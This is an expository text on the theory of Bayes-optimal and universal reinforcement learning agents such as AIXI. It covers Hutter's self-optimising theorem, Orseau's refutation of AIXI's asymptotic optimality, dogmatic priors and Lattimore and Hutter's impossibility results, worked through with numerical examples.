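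If the untried arm is good, the learner that never tries it does badly by both measures. Its regret grows by 0.4 each round, and every round adds to its count for any tolerance below 0.4.

Both kinds of guarantee rely on a world small enough for the learner to revisit states and gather statistics on them. In a general environment the whole history may matter, and no history ever occurs twice. Leike and his co-authors describe asymptotic optimality in mean as essentially a PAC guarantee without a rate. They think concrete rates are probably impossible for environment classes as large as theirs.

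## Hutter's theorem on Bayesian learners

The learner that never tries the second arm maximises expected reward under its own prior, but its value stays 0.4 below the informed agent's forever. In 2002 Hutter found a condition that rules this out. If any policy is self-optimising in a class of environments, meaning that its value converges to the informed agent's, then the Bayes-optimal learner is self-optimising in that class too. The theorem requires nothing else of the class, so it also covers environments in which the whole history matters and no situation recurs. It holds for any prior that gives every environment a positive weight.

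Hutter proves two versions of the theorem. The first applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime and compares total rewards, so it is about regret. The second applies to a discounting agent that lives forever and is about the value gap.

### Bounding the loss over a fixed lifetime

Suppose the agent acts for exactly $m$ steps and weights all rewards equally. The Bayes-optimal learner $\pi_\xi$ maximises expected total reward in the mixture $\xi$. Let $\tilde\pi$ be any other policy.

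A policy's expected reward in the mixture is, like its value, the weighted average of its expected rewards in the separate environments, a property Hutter calls linearity. Averaging the informed agents' rewards with the same weights gives a fixed number that doesn't depend on the policy. So the policy with the highest expected reward in the mixture also has the lowest weighted regret:

$$\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,R_m(\pi_\xi,\nu)\;\le\;\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,R_m(\tilde\pi,\nu).$$

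Regret is never negative, so no single term on the left can exceed the whole sum. Keeping only the term for the true environment and dividing by its weight gives

$$R_m(\pi_\xi,\mu)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu)}\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,R_m(\tilde\pi,\nu).$$

Suppose there are two environments, each with weight 0.5, and the rival loses 2 units in one and 4 in the other. The rival's weighted loss is 3. The Bayes-optimal learner's weighted loss is no higher, so it loses at most $3/0.5=6$ units in either environment. Because the weights are equal, its two losses can't add up to more than the rival's total of 6, so it can lose 6 in one environment only if it loses nothing in the other.

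A small prior weight makes the bound much weaker. If the environment where the rival loses 2 has a weight of only 0.01, the rival's weighted loss is $0.01\times 2+0.99\times 4=3.98$, and the bound for that environment is $3.98/0.01=398$. This bound is uninformative for an agent that lives 100 steps, since such an agent can't lose more than 100.

### Passing to the limit

If the rival's regret grows more slowly than the lifetime $m$ in each of finitely many environments, so does its weighted regret. Multiplying by $1/w(\mu)$ does not change this, because that factor does not depend on $m$. The Bayes-optimal learner's average regret $R_m/m$ therefore also goes to zero.

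The constant affects how long this takes. Suppose the rival's average regret is $m^{-1/3}$ in every environment. If the true environment has a prior weight of 0.5, the bound on the Bayes-optimal learner's average regret falls to 0.1 after 8,000 steps. With a weight of 0.001, it takes a trillion steps.

An infinite class needs one more step, because the rival may learn some environments far more slowly than others. We can choose finitely many environments so that the rest have a total weight of at most 0.01. Regret per step never exceeds 1, so the rest add at most 0.01 to the weighted average. Since there are finitely many chosen environments, one of them is the slowest to learn, and over a long enough lifetime the rival's average regret is below 0.01 even there. The weighted average is then below 0.02. The same argument works for any positive number in place of 0.01, so the average goes to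 zero. But the argument gives no rate, because it doesn't bound how long the slowest environment takes.

Some classes have no suitable rival. In the two-door example, every policy's regrets in the two worlds add up to $m$, so no policy's average regret vanishes in both. The condition fails, so the theorem implies nothing about the Bayes-optimal learner.

This version has a drawback, which Hutter calls its "unattractive point". An agent planning for 100 steps and an agent planning for 1,000 are different agents and may act differently from the start. The theorem covers a series of agents with longer and longer lives, not a single agent as it ages. Moving the end of the plan further away as the agent ages is not a safe fix. Hutter warns that an agent that plans up to step $k^2$ when it is at step $k$, for example, can perform very poorly.

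### An agent that lives forever

Discounting removes the need for a last step. The proof then starts from the history $h$ at step $t$ and lets a rival $\tilde\pi_t$ take over at that point. The same reasoning as before gives

$$V^*_\mu(h)-V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu(h)\;\le\;\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h)}\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\big(V^*_\nu(h)-V^{\tilde\pi_t}_\nu(h)\big).$$

The left side is the value gap $G_t$ of the Bayes-optimal learner. The rival can be a different policy at every step.

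The denominator is now the posterior weight of the true environment, which changes with the evidence. If it could fall to zero, the bound would be useless even against an excellent rival. Hutter rules this out using the ratio $\xi(h)/\mu(h)$, which equals $w(\mu)/w(\mu\mid h)$. If the slot machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal prior weights, and the true rate is 80%, the ratio starts at 1. A payout lowers it to $0.5/0.8=0.625$, and a failure raises it to $0.5/0.2=2.5$. Its expected value after the first pull is therefore $0.8\times 0.625+0.2\times 2.5=1$, the same as before.

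In general the expected ratio never rises, like the fortune of a gambler who can't go into debt and plays a game that is fair or worse. With probability 1 such a fortune converges to a finite value, so the posterior weight of the truth stays above some positive number. The chance that the weight ever falls below 1% of its starting value, even temporarily, is at most 1%.

The sum on the right goes to zero if the rivals' value gaps do. For an infinite class, the proof again sets aside environments of small total weight, and the gambler's argument shows that their posterior weight is unlikely ever to become large compared with the true environment's. The learner's own value gap therefore goes to zero with probability 1.

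The proof does not require the learner to identify the true environment. Two environments may keep their posterior weights forever if they differ only in the results of actions the learner never takes. The theorem guarantees that the learner's performance still approaches the optimum, provided that some policy achieves this in every environment in the class.

### Markov decision processes and the growing horizon

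Applying the theorem requires finding the rival policies. Hutter does this for ergodic Markov decision processes, which he defines as those where at least one policy visits every state infinitely often. For finite processes, this is the weaker property that the previous section called communicating, so the delivery robot's two floors qualify.

For a lifetime of $m$ steps, Hutter's rival acts at random for the first $k_0$ steps and estimates the transition probabilities from what it has seen. It then follows the policy that would be optimal if the estimates were exact. The random phase reduces the average reward per step by at most $k_0/m$, and the estimation errors reduce it by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{k_0}$. Choosing $k_0=m^{2/3}$ balances the two losses, and the average loss then shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$. With a lifetime of a million steps, the rival spends 10,000 steps (1%) acting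 at random.

The constant in front of $m^{-1/3}$ may be enormous, because an agent acting at random can take a very long time to reach a remote state. Hutter's argument uses a lower bound on the chance of reaching a given state within $S-1$ random steps. With 10 states, 4 actions and a smallest transition probability of 0.1, this bound is about $4\times 10^{-15}$.

The theorem requires only that such a rival exists, and a rival with lower regret gives a stronger guarantee. UCRL2 has regret of order $\sqrt{m}$ in communicating processes, up to logarithmic factors. Substituting this bound into the inequality shows that, for a finite class of such processes, the Bayes-optimal learner's regret also grows no faster than $\sqrt{m}$, up to logarithmic factors, although unlike UCRL2 it never computes an upper confidence bound.

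In the discounted version, the rival that takes over at step $t$ ignores the history. It explores from scratch for a while and then exploits what it has found. These rivals serve only to bound the loss of the Bayes-optimal learner, since an agent that switched to a new one at every step would never stop exploring.

For the rival's value gap to vanish as $t$ grows, the exploration phase must lengthen without limit, so that the estimates become accurate, and must also take up a vanishing share of the remaining discount weight. Under geometric discounting, these requirements conflict. With $\gamma=0.99$, a phase of 500 steps uses 99.3% of the remaining weight whenever it starts. Under power discounting with $\gamma_t=t^{-2}$, the same phase uses about half of the remaining weight if it starts at step 500 and only 0.05% if it starts at step one million. Hutter's condition is that $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$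 goes to 1, which makes the effective horizon grow without limit.

With such a discount, the Bayes-optimal learner is self-optimising for any finite or countable class of ergodic processes. There are uncountably many ergodic processes, but those with rational transition probabilities are countable and approximate the rest arbitrarily closely. Hutter expected most of the results to carry over to continuous families under mild conditions. He believed the discounted result was new even for slot machines. Earlier self-optimising policies were either designed by hand or were Bayesian policies for a lifetime fixed in advance.

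### Why the untried arm is not a counterexample

On the machine with the untried arm, a policy that tries the second arm once and then always plays the better arm has no value gap after that first try. At $\gamma=0.5$ the Bayes-optimal learner never tries the second arm, so it keeps a gap of 0.4 in the good world, where that arm gives a reward of 1. This looks like a counterexample to the theorem, a class in which some policy succeeds and the Bayes-optimal learner fails.

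The successful policy's gap vanishes on its own history, which contains a pull of the second arm. The inequality above compares the two policies on the same history. To conclude anything about the Bayes-optimal learner, we need the history it produces. Hutter points out that this history is usually hard to characterise, so in practice we have to prove that the rivals converge on all histories, whatever actions they contain.

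One of those histories contains only safe pulls, and no policy does well in both worlds after it. At $\gamma=0.5$, a rival that tries the second arm at once loses nothing in the good world but 0.3 in the bad one. A rival that never tries it loses 0.4 in the good world and nothing in the bad one. A rival can also delay the trial or randomize it, but even the best such compromise loses about 0.17 in each world. These losses don't depend on the number of safe pulls, so no sequence of rivals has a gap that vanishes in both worlds on this history, and the theorem's condition fails.

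The inequality still holds. For the rival that tries at once, the weighted loss is $0.3\times 0+0.7\times 0.3=0.21$, and dividing by the good world's weight of 0.3 gives a bound of 0.7. The learner's actual gap is 0.4, which is below this. But the bound never shrinks, because safe pulls don't change the posterior.

If the Bayes-optimal learner started with the successful policy's history, it would already know the second arm's reward and would choose correctly. The theorem applies in that case. At $\gamma=0.5$, however, the learner has no reason to produce such a history itself.

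A growing horizon gives the learner a reason to try the other arm. With $\gamma_t=t^{-2}$, a single trial at round $t$ takes up about $1/t$ of the remaining weight, so the rival that tries the arm at once loses only about $0.6/t$ in the bad world. The rival's gap now vanishes in both worlds, even if all earlier pulls were safe. The theorem then implies that the Bayes-optimal learner must eventually try the arm, since otherwise its gap in the good world would stay at 0.4. With the prior of 0.3, it first tries the arm in round 6. With a prior of 0.01, which is too low for a trial even at $\gamma=0.99$, it does so in round 296.

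The distinction between histories also separates Hutter's property from strong asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter define only on the learner's own history. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes being self-optimising as roughly "off-policy asymptotic optimality". Kim and Lee construct a learner called AIQI that predicts its future rewards directly, without a model of the environment. If one of its candidate predictors is correct, AIQI's value gap on its own history eventually stays below a tolerance chosen in advance. Kim and Lee show that AIQI need not be self-optimising, because it may do badly if it takes over after another policy's history.

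### Pareto optimality

One of Hutter's guarantees for the Bayes-optimal learner holds for any class of environments, even the two doors. The learner is Pareto-optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. If another policy did, it would also have a higher value in the mixture, because that value is a weighted sum of the policy's values in the individual environments. This is impossible, since the Bayes-optimal learner maximises value in the mixture.

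Hutter strengthens this to "balanced" Pareto optimality. If another policy does better than the Bayesian learner in some environments, its prior-weighted gains there can't exceed its prior-weighted losses elsewhere. At $\gamma=0.5$, trying the second arm gains 0.4 in the good world and loses 0.3 in the bad one. The prior gives these worlds weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so the weighted gain is 0.12 and the weighted loss is 0.21.

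Both guarantees are weak in very large classes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that every policy is Pareto-optimal in the class of all computable environments. If two policies act differently after some history, the class contains an environment that leads to this history and then rewards one choice forever and the other never, and another that does the reverse. So neither policy is at least as good as the other in every environment. Balanced Pareto optimality excludes some policies, but which ones depends entirely on the prior.

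### Self-AIXI and the Bayes-optimal learner as benchmark

Hutter's theorem measures the Bayes-optimal learner against the informed agent. The Bayes-optimal learner can also be the benchmark for a simpler agent. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) compares an agent called Self-AIXI with AIXI, the Bayes-optimal learner for the class of all computable environments.

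Self-AIXI replaces the Bayes-optimal learner's expectimax search with a prediction of its own behaviour. Besides the mixture $\xi$ over environments it maintains a second mixture $\zeta$ over policies, and it updates $\zeta$ on the actions it has taken. At each step it chooses

$$\pi_S(h)=\arg\max_a\,Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a),$$

where $Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h,a)$ is the value it expects in the mixture $\xi$ if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards acts as $\zeta$ predicts. Only the present action is optimised. This choice is at least as good as what $\zeta$ predicted, and it becomes new data for $\zeta$, which then predicts a slightly better agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) compares this to human planning, in which people make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

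Catt and his co-authors prove that, on the histories Self-AIXI generates, the expected difference between its value and the Bayes-optimal learner's goes to zero when both values are taken in the mixture $\xi$. A second result extends this to values in the true environment, under the further condition that the mixture comes to predict correctly what would happen if the Bayes-optimal policy took over.

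Neither result implies that Self-AIXI approaches the informed agent. At $\gamma=0.5$, the Bayes-optimal learner never tries the untried arm in the machine example, so an agent that matched it perfectly there would never try that arm either.

The proof also makes two assumptions about the agent. The first is that the class of policies behind $\zeta$ contains Self-AIXI's own policy. Catt and his co-authors leave it to future work to find interesting classes for which this holds. The second, which they call being "sensible off-policy", is needed because an agent that looks one step ahead can miss an improvement that takes two steps. Suppose button A always pays 0.5, and pressing button B twice in a row pays nothing the first time and then 1 at every step from the second press on. If the agent predicts that it would return to A after pressing B once, then with $\gamma=0.9$ that press is worth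 $0.9\times 0.5=0.45$, less than the 0.5 from staying with A. The agent therefore stays with A, even though pressing B twice is worth 0.9. The assumption excludes such cases by limiting how much further the agent can fall below the optimum after deviating once from its policy.

Catt and colleagues conjectured that Self-AIXI satisfies the second assumption except in exotic classes. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) have since given a counterexample in which Self-AIXI doesn't converge to AIXI, so the assumption can't be dropped. In experiments with computable approximations, Catt and colleagues found that self-prediction beat planning in three environments and equalled it in two.

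Catt and his co-authors also prove a version of Hutter's theorem for Self-AIXI, again with the informed agent as the benchmark. This version also requires that, on every history, the value of following $\zeta$ in the mixture eventually be at least as high as that of the rival policies. They have not found an interesting class that satisfies this condition. They use geometric discounting throughout, under which Hutter's argument for ergodic processes fails, and they concede that there may be no widely recognised class with self-optimising policies for such a discount.

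Kim and Lee avoid the "sensible off-policy" assumption by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability at every step. Any short sequence of actions, such as pressing B twice, then keeps occurring, so the agent gets evidence about it. They prove that this version is asymptotically optimal up to a small tolerance, although they still assume that the agent's model of itself includes the truth.

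## AIXI and why it can stop exploring

Hutter's theorem applies only to classes of environments that have a self-optimising policy. Leike and Hutter point out that the class of all computable environments, for which AIXI is the Bayes-optimal learner, has no such policy. Hutter still expected AIXI to approach the informed agent, at least on average over time. In some environments it does not, because it comes to expect too little from further exploration and then misses a large improvement.

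### AIμ, AIXI and the universal prior

Hutter calls the informed agent AIμ. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, his overview of the theory, obtains AIXI from it by replacing $\mu$ with a mixture $\xi$ over all computable environments. The prior weights in this mixture favour short programs:

$$w(\nu)\propto 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$ on a fixed universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. An environment whose shortest program is 100 bits long has 1,024 times the weight of one whose shortest program is 110 bits long. Every computable environment has some weight.

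Feeding the machine random bits leads to an equivalent mixture. A particular program $p$ of length $|p|$ then comes up with probability $2^{-|p|}$, and

$$\xi(h)=\sum_{p}2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum covers all programs that output the percepts in $h$ when they receive the actions in $h$. No algorithm can calculate this sum exactly, so nobody can build AIXI.

Ray Solomonoff introduced the universal prior in the 1960s for predicting sequences, which it does very well. If a program of $|p|$ bits generates an infinite sequence of bits, a predictor with this prior makes at most about $1.4\,|p|$ mistakes in total, according to Leike. Switching to another universal machine changes the bound only by a constant.

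A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes. What AIXI certainly learns is therefore more limited. For any policy $\pi$ that the agent follows in $\mu$,

$$V^{\pi}_{\xi}(h)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h)\to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy becomes correct, but its estimates for policies it doesn't follow can stay wrong forever, and one of those policies may be much better.

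Hutter initially claimed, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2000), that with an ever-growing horizon AIXI can learn "every problem $\mu$ of relevance", in the sense that its probability of making a wrong decision tends to zero. He proposed to call such an agent asymptotically optimal. This criterion compares AIXI's actions with those of the optimal non-learning agent. According to Lattimore and Hutter, he later conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable stochastic environments.

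### A search that takes up the whole horizon

Orseau refuted the conjecture in 2010 and extended the refutation in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). Leike's short version of the proof uses two environments.

In the first environment, $\mu$, the agent can either stay or search. Staying gives a reward of 1/2 at every step. A search that begins at step $t$ gives no reward for $H_t(1/t)$ steps and then returns the agent to its starting point. By the definition of the effective horizon, the steps after the search carry at most $1/t$ of the remaining discount weight. AIμ therefore never searches. A search at step 100, for example, is worth at most 0.01, while staying forever is worth 0.5.

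The length of a search depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma=0.9$, a search that begins at step 100 lasts 44 steps, and one that begins at step 10,000 lasts 88. Under power discounting with $\gamma_t=t^{-2}$, a search that begins at step 100 lasts nearly 10,000 steps. A growing horizon eventually made the Bayes-optimal learner try the untried arm, but it doesn't help here because a search takes up almost the entire horizon, however long that is.

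The proof first shows that AIXI searches only finitely often in $\mu$. Suppose it searched infinitely often. At the start of each search, the true value of its policy is at most $1/t$, which goes to zero. AIXI's estimate of that value becomes correct over time, so the estimate must also be close to zero at the start of late searches.

But the estimate can't fall that low. The environment $\mu$ is deterministic, and nothing AIXI has seen contradicts it, so its posterior weight is at least its prior weight $w(\mu)$. Staying forever would earn 1/2 in $\mu$, which gives this policy a value of at least $w(\mu)/2$ in the mixture. AIXI maximises value in the mixture, so

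$$V^*_\xi(h)\;\ge\;\frac{w(\mu)}{2}$$

after every history that it produces in $\mu$. This is a fixed positive number, and an estimate that stays above it can't approach zero. AIXI therefore stops searching after some step $t_0$.

The second environment, $\nu$, is identical to $\mu$ before step $t_0$. From step $t_0$ on, searching always gives a reward of 1. $\nu$ is computable even if nobody can calculate $t_0$, because computability only requires that a program containing the right number exists, and such a program exists for every number.

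AIXI sees the same thing in $\nu$ as it would in $\mu$, because the two environments behave identically before $t_0$ and afterwards differ only in the results of searching, which AIXI no longer does. It continues to stay and earns 1/2 per step. An informed agent that took over at any step from $t_0$ on would search at once and earn 1 per step, so the value gap is 1/2 at every such step. The average gap therefore converges to 1/2, and AIXI fails all three kinds of asymptotic optimality.

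### Why AIXI does not check again

AIXI gives some weight to $\nu$, so it accounts for the possibility that searching has become worthwhile. A small class of environments shows why this doesn't make it search. Let $\mu$ have prior weight 1/2. For each $k=1,2,3,\dots$, let $\nu_k$, with prior weight $2^{-(k+1)}$, be the environment in which searches are worthwhile if they begin at step $k$ or later. All the weights, including that of $\mu$, add up to 1.

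Suppose a Bayes-optimal learner with this prior has searched at step 5 and found nothing. That rules out $\nu_1$ to $\nu_5$. The remaining $\nu_k$ have a total prior weight of 1/64, against 32/64 for $\mu$, so the learner now assigns a probability of 1/33 to searching ever finding anything.

At step 100, a new search is worth at most

$$\tfrac{1}{33}\times 1+\tfrac{32}{33}\times 0.01\approx 0.04,$$

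while staying is worth 0.5. The learner would search only if it thought the chance of success was nearly one half. Waiting doesn't raise the chance above 1/33, because staying pays the same in all the remaining environments and provides no evidence about them. At step one million the learner still gives at most this probability to success, and it never searches again. If $\nu_6$ is the true environment, searching became worthwhile one step after the learner's last attempt began, and the learner will never find out.

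Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". AIXI has a policy that it correctly values at 1/2, and the expected benefit of looking for a better one is too small to justify the reward it expects to give up while looking.

### Which priors, horizons and environments the result covers

The proof requires only that every computable environment have a positive prior weight and that the agent maximise expected discounted reward under that prior, updated on its history. It doesn't use the preference for short programs, so it applies to every Bayes-optimal learner for this class. The step $t_0$ depends on the prior, so the environment where the learner fails does too.

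The discount function must be computable, because the environment must compute how long a search should last. It must also always give some weight to the future, since the result concerns an agent that lives forever. Beyond these two conditions, the effective horizon can be constant or grow at any rate.

Both environments in the proof are deterministic, so the conjecture fails for AIXI even without randomness. Leike's version of the theorem covers any class that includes all computable environments. The theorem doesn't contradict Hutter's result for ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon, because Orseau's searches get longer as the horizon grows, while the time needed to explore such a process doesn't increase with the horizon.

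The theorem also does not imply that AIXI does badly everywhere, since in $\mu$ it eventually chooses the same action as AIμ at every step. Nor does the theorem cover agents that explore more than their prior recommends. Lattimore and Hutter show that an agent similar to AIXI, with such exploration added, is weakly asymptotically optimal in deterministic computable environments under some discount functions, including geometric ones.

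### The dogmatic prior

Orseau starts with a prior and constructs an environment in which the learner fails. For any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, Leike and Hutter construct a prior that makes AIXI follow $\pi$ and still gives positive weight to every computable environment.

Start with an ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. Let $\rho$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays 0 forever from the agent's first deviation. In the version of the proof in Leike's thesis, the new mixture is

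$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho$$

for a small positive number $\varepsilon$. If the agent has followed $\pi$ so far, and following it further has a value above $\varepsilon$ in $\xi$, then the action that $\pi$ prescribes is the only optimal action under $\xi'$.

For example, let $\varepsilon=0.1$, and suppose that following $\pi$ is worth 0.3. This is its value in both $\xi$ and $\rho$, because the two behave identically while the agent obeys. If the agent deviates, it expects to get nothing with probability 0.9. With probability 0.1 there is no punishment, and its value is then at most 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most

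$$0.9\times 0+0.1\times 1=0.1.$$

The agent obeys, and will consider deviating only if the value of obedience falls to 0.1 or below. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, that threshold would be 0.001.

While the agent obeys, $\xi$ and $\rho$ give its percepts the same probabilities, so after a million steps the probability of punishment is still 0.9. If the true environment would give a reward of 1 at every step after a deviation, the informed agent's value is 1 and the learner's is 0.3, and this gap of 0.7 is permanent. A single deviation would show that no punishment follows. The untried arm is a small example of the same problem.

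Leike and Hutter apply this to sequence prediction, with a reward of 1 for each correct bit. A policy that gets every third bit right earns an average of 1/3 per bit. With the dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI also gets only a third right, while random guessing would get half. Under other dogmatic priors, AIXI can get stuck on any slot machine arm with a positive average payout, or in any rewarding loop of a Markov decision process.

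An agent that looks only one step ahead escapes in the prediction task. When $\pi$ is about to predict the wrong bit and the agent has learned to expect this, obeying $\pi$ has almost no value over a single step. The agent then has little to lose by deviating, and doing so shows that the threat is false.

Ergodic Markov decision processes with a growing horizon are another exception. They have no permanent traps, so a prior restricted to them gives no weight to permanent punishment. It can still give weight to rooms that are very hard to leave. If an agent looks 459 steps ahead, a room with no rewards and a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step is almost as bad as a trap. This is why Leike says a dogmatic prior can also lock in a Bayesian learner in ergodic processes if its horizon is bounded. With a growing horizon, even a million steps eventually become a small part of the future,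 so the threat loses its effect.

### Intelligence scores that depend on the prior

The dogmatic prior affects a proposed measure of intelligence. Legg and Hutter define a policy's intelligence as its average initial value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu(\epsilon),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the empty history. This equals the policy's value in the mixture, so AIXI gets the highest possible score if the measure uses AIXI's own prior.

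AIXI can score close to zero if the measure uses a different prior from AIXI's own. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent starts with the same action as AIXI, and 1 forever if it starts with any other action. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and spreads the rest over all computable environments, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while every policy that starts with another action scores at least 0.999.

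Leike and Hutter also prove that, conversely, any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitably chosen universal prior. A policy of doing nothing, for example, can be almost maximally intelligent by this measure.

If the agent cares only about the first $m$ steps, a single prior can make all policies equally good. Suppose there are two buttons, and every program begins with $m$ random bits that determine at which steps the machine swaps them. All bit strings are equally likely, so pressing left and pressing right lead to the same probabilities for everything that follows within the $m$ steps. Leike and Hutter consider this prior unnatural because it depends on the agent's lifetime, and for a lifetime of 1,000 steps it would have no programs shorter than 1,000 bits.

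### Attempts to exclude bad priors

A universal prior comes from a universal machine, so one could try to rule out dogmatic priors by requiring the machine to be natural. Leike and Hutter examine the idea that two machines are similarly natural if each can simulate the other with a short additional program. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the dogmatic machine needs about 4 extra bits to simulate the original one. For the original machine to simulate the dogmatic one, the additional program must describe the original machine, the policy $\pi$ and the number $\varepsilon$, which doesn't take many bits if they are simple, and a policy such as "always press left" is very simple.

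Those 4 bits would hardly matter for prediction, since they would raise Solomonoff's bound by fewer than six mistakes over an infinite sequence. But for an acting agent, they can determine whether it ever tries the other button. To limit the length of the additional program, somebody also still has to choose a standard machine to compare others with. Leike and Hutter mention that Müller tried to derive natural machines from how easily they simulate one another, but the probability distribution his method needs does not exist.

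A participant in *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes another remedy. The participant argues that no single prior is correct, so developers should include a phase of pure learning in which an operator overrides the agent's controls and makes it try various actions. This would work against the prior above, because the first forced deviation that brought a reward would rule out $\rho$.

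But under another dogmatic prior, the agent could expect punishment only for deviations after step 10,000. If the learning phase ended at that step, nothing the agent saw during it would count against this belief. A forced phase can correct many mistaken beliefs about what happens during it, but no fixed length is enough for every universal prior.

### Bayes-optimality as a standard

These results led Leike and Hutter to regard AIXI as a "relative theory of intelligence" that depends on the choice of universal machine. They conclude that every remaining optimality result for AIXI is either trivial or dependent on this choice. Leike rejects Bayes-optimality as a criterion for the same reason. For any computable policy, a suitable dogmatic prior brings AIXI's value arbitrarily close to that policy's value in every environment, so we learn almost nothing about an agent's performance from knowing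 that it is Bayes-optimal for some prior.

Orseau refuted the conjecture but defends AIXI's behaviour, calling it suboptimal "in a certain sense" but "still the most rational one". In the search example, the learner assigns success a probability of at most 1/33, and making it search at step 100 would lower its expected value from 0.5 to 0.04. An observer who knows that $\nu_6$ is the true environment can see that the search would be worthwhile, but the learner doesn't know this, and in $\mu$ the same search would waste almost the whole horizon.

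This defence is convincing for the example because the learner's low estimate rests partly on evidence from the failed search at step 5. It is weaker for the dogmatic prior, where the 0.9 probability of punishment rests on no evidence. A defender can reply that the belief is at fault, and that an agent who holds it is still right to obey. This reply is consistent, but it makes Bayes-optimality only a test of whether an agent acts sensibly on its beliefs. Judging whether those beliefs are reasonable requires a separate test, which a preference for simple machines doesn't provide.

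In *aixi can be arbitrarily bad*, another LessWrong discussion of the result, a participant suggests that even without a correct prior there may be a "right prior for me", which designers could try to extract from a person and build into an agent. A reply points out that priors are hard to separate from preferences. Expected value multiplies each environment's weight by the reward there, so doubling an environment's weight has the same effect on choices as doubling how much the agent cares about it. If so, disagreement about the prior may partly be disagreement about what the agent should care about, which evidence can't settle.

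Asymptotic optimality avoids this dependence on the prior, but Leike and Hutter doubt that even its weak form is a good standard. To achieve it, a Bayesian agent must be modified to take exploratory actions that, by its own beliefs, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

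## Lattimore and Hutter's limits on what any learner can achieve

Orseau's refutation leaves open whether a learner that explores more than is optimal under its beliefs could approach the informed agent in every computable environment. Lattimore and Hutter asked whether any learner can do this. Their answer depends on whether the value gap must vanish outright or only on average, whether a computer could run the learner, and how fast the learner's horizon grows with age.

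Lattimore and Hutter study the class of all deterministic computable environments, in which a program computes each percept from the history and the latest action. They exclude random environments to keep the proofs simple. This does not weaken the impossibility results, because an asymptotically optimal learner must succeed in every environment of its class, and adding random environments can only make that harder. They justify considering only computable environments by a strong form of the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that the physical universe is computable, perhaps with some random noise. If so, larger classes are not of much interest.

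### Why the gap cannot vanish outright

Suppose an agent has two buttons, "up" and "down". In the environment $\mu$, up always gives a reward of 1/2 and down always gives a reward of 0. The informed agent presses up forever and has a value of 1/2.

Here, a run of consecutive steps counts as long if it carries more than a quarter of the discount weight that remained when it began. Under geometric discounting with $\gamma=0.99$, a run of 29 or more steps is long, no matter when it begins.

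A learner that presses down throughout a long run earns nothing on more than a quarter of the weight and at most 1/2 on the rest. Its value at the start of the run is therefore below $\tfrac34\times\tfrac12=\tfrac38$, and its value gap is above 1/8. If the learner is strongly asymptotically optimal, its gap eventually stays below 1/8, so it can begin only finitely many long runs of down. Let $T$ be a step after which it never begins another.

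Now let $\nu$ be an environment identical to $\mu$ before step $T$. From step $T$ on, up still gives a reward of 1/2, and down still gives a reward of 0 until the agent completes a long run of down that began at step $T$ or later. The press that completes the run gives a reward of 1, as does every later press of down.

A deterministic learner behaves in $\nu$ exactly as it does in $\mu$. It never completes the run, so it never sees a reward that $\mu$ would not have given, and it earns at most 1/2 per step. An informed agent that took over at any step $t\ge T$ would press down from then on. The presses before the reward begins carry at most a quarter of the remaining weight, since otherwise the run would already have been long. The informed agent's value is therefore at least 3/4, and

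$$G_t\;\ge\;\tfrac34-\tfrac12\;=\;\tfrac14\qquad\text{for every } t\ge T.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the informed agent earns nothing for the first 28 steps, which carry 24.5% of the discounted weight, and then earns 1 at every step, so its value is 0.755.

The learner in $\nu$ could collect the higher reward at any time by pressing down for long enough, so it isn't trapped like an agent behind the wrong one of two doors. It doesn't do this, because strong optimality in $\mu$ requires it to eventually stop trying, and $\nu$ starts rewarding such attempts just afterwards. The gap in $\nu$ never falls below 1/4 after step $T$, so the learner isn't even weakly optimal there. To do better in $\nu$, it would have to keep making long runs of down in $\mu$ too, where they are wasted.

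Lattimore and Hutter's remark that a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop exploring is slightly too strong, because the proof excludes only long runs of exploration. A learner whose horizon grows can keep pressing down occasionally forever, because a single press takes up a smaller and smaller share of its future, but single presses never unlock the reward in $\nu$.

The proof applies to every deterministic policy, including those that no computer could run. It requires a computable discount function, because $\nu$ has to calculate when a run becomes long. Lattimore and Hutter think strongly optimal policies probably exist for some incomputable discount functions, but they expect these functions to be "somewhat pathological and not realistic".

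### An environment that rewards disagreement

Weak optimality lets a learner keep exploring as long as the share of time it spends on mistakes shrinks toward zero. No deterministic learner that a computer can run meets even this standard.

If the learner $\pi$ is a computer program, another program can include a copy of it. Let the environment run this copy on the history so far and pay

$$r=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the action differs from } \pi(h),\\ 0 & \text{if it is the same.}\end{cases}$$

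The learner always takes the action that its own program prescribes, so it earns 0 at every step. An informed agent calculates what the learner would do, does something else, and earns 1 at every step. The value gap is therefore 1 throughout, under any discount function.

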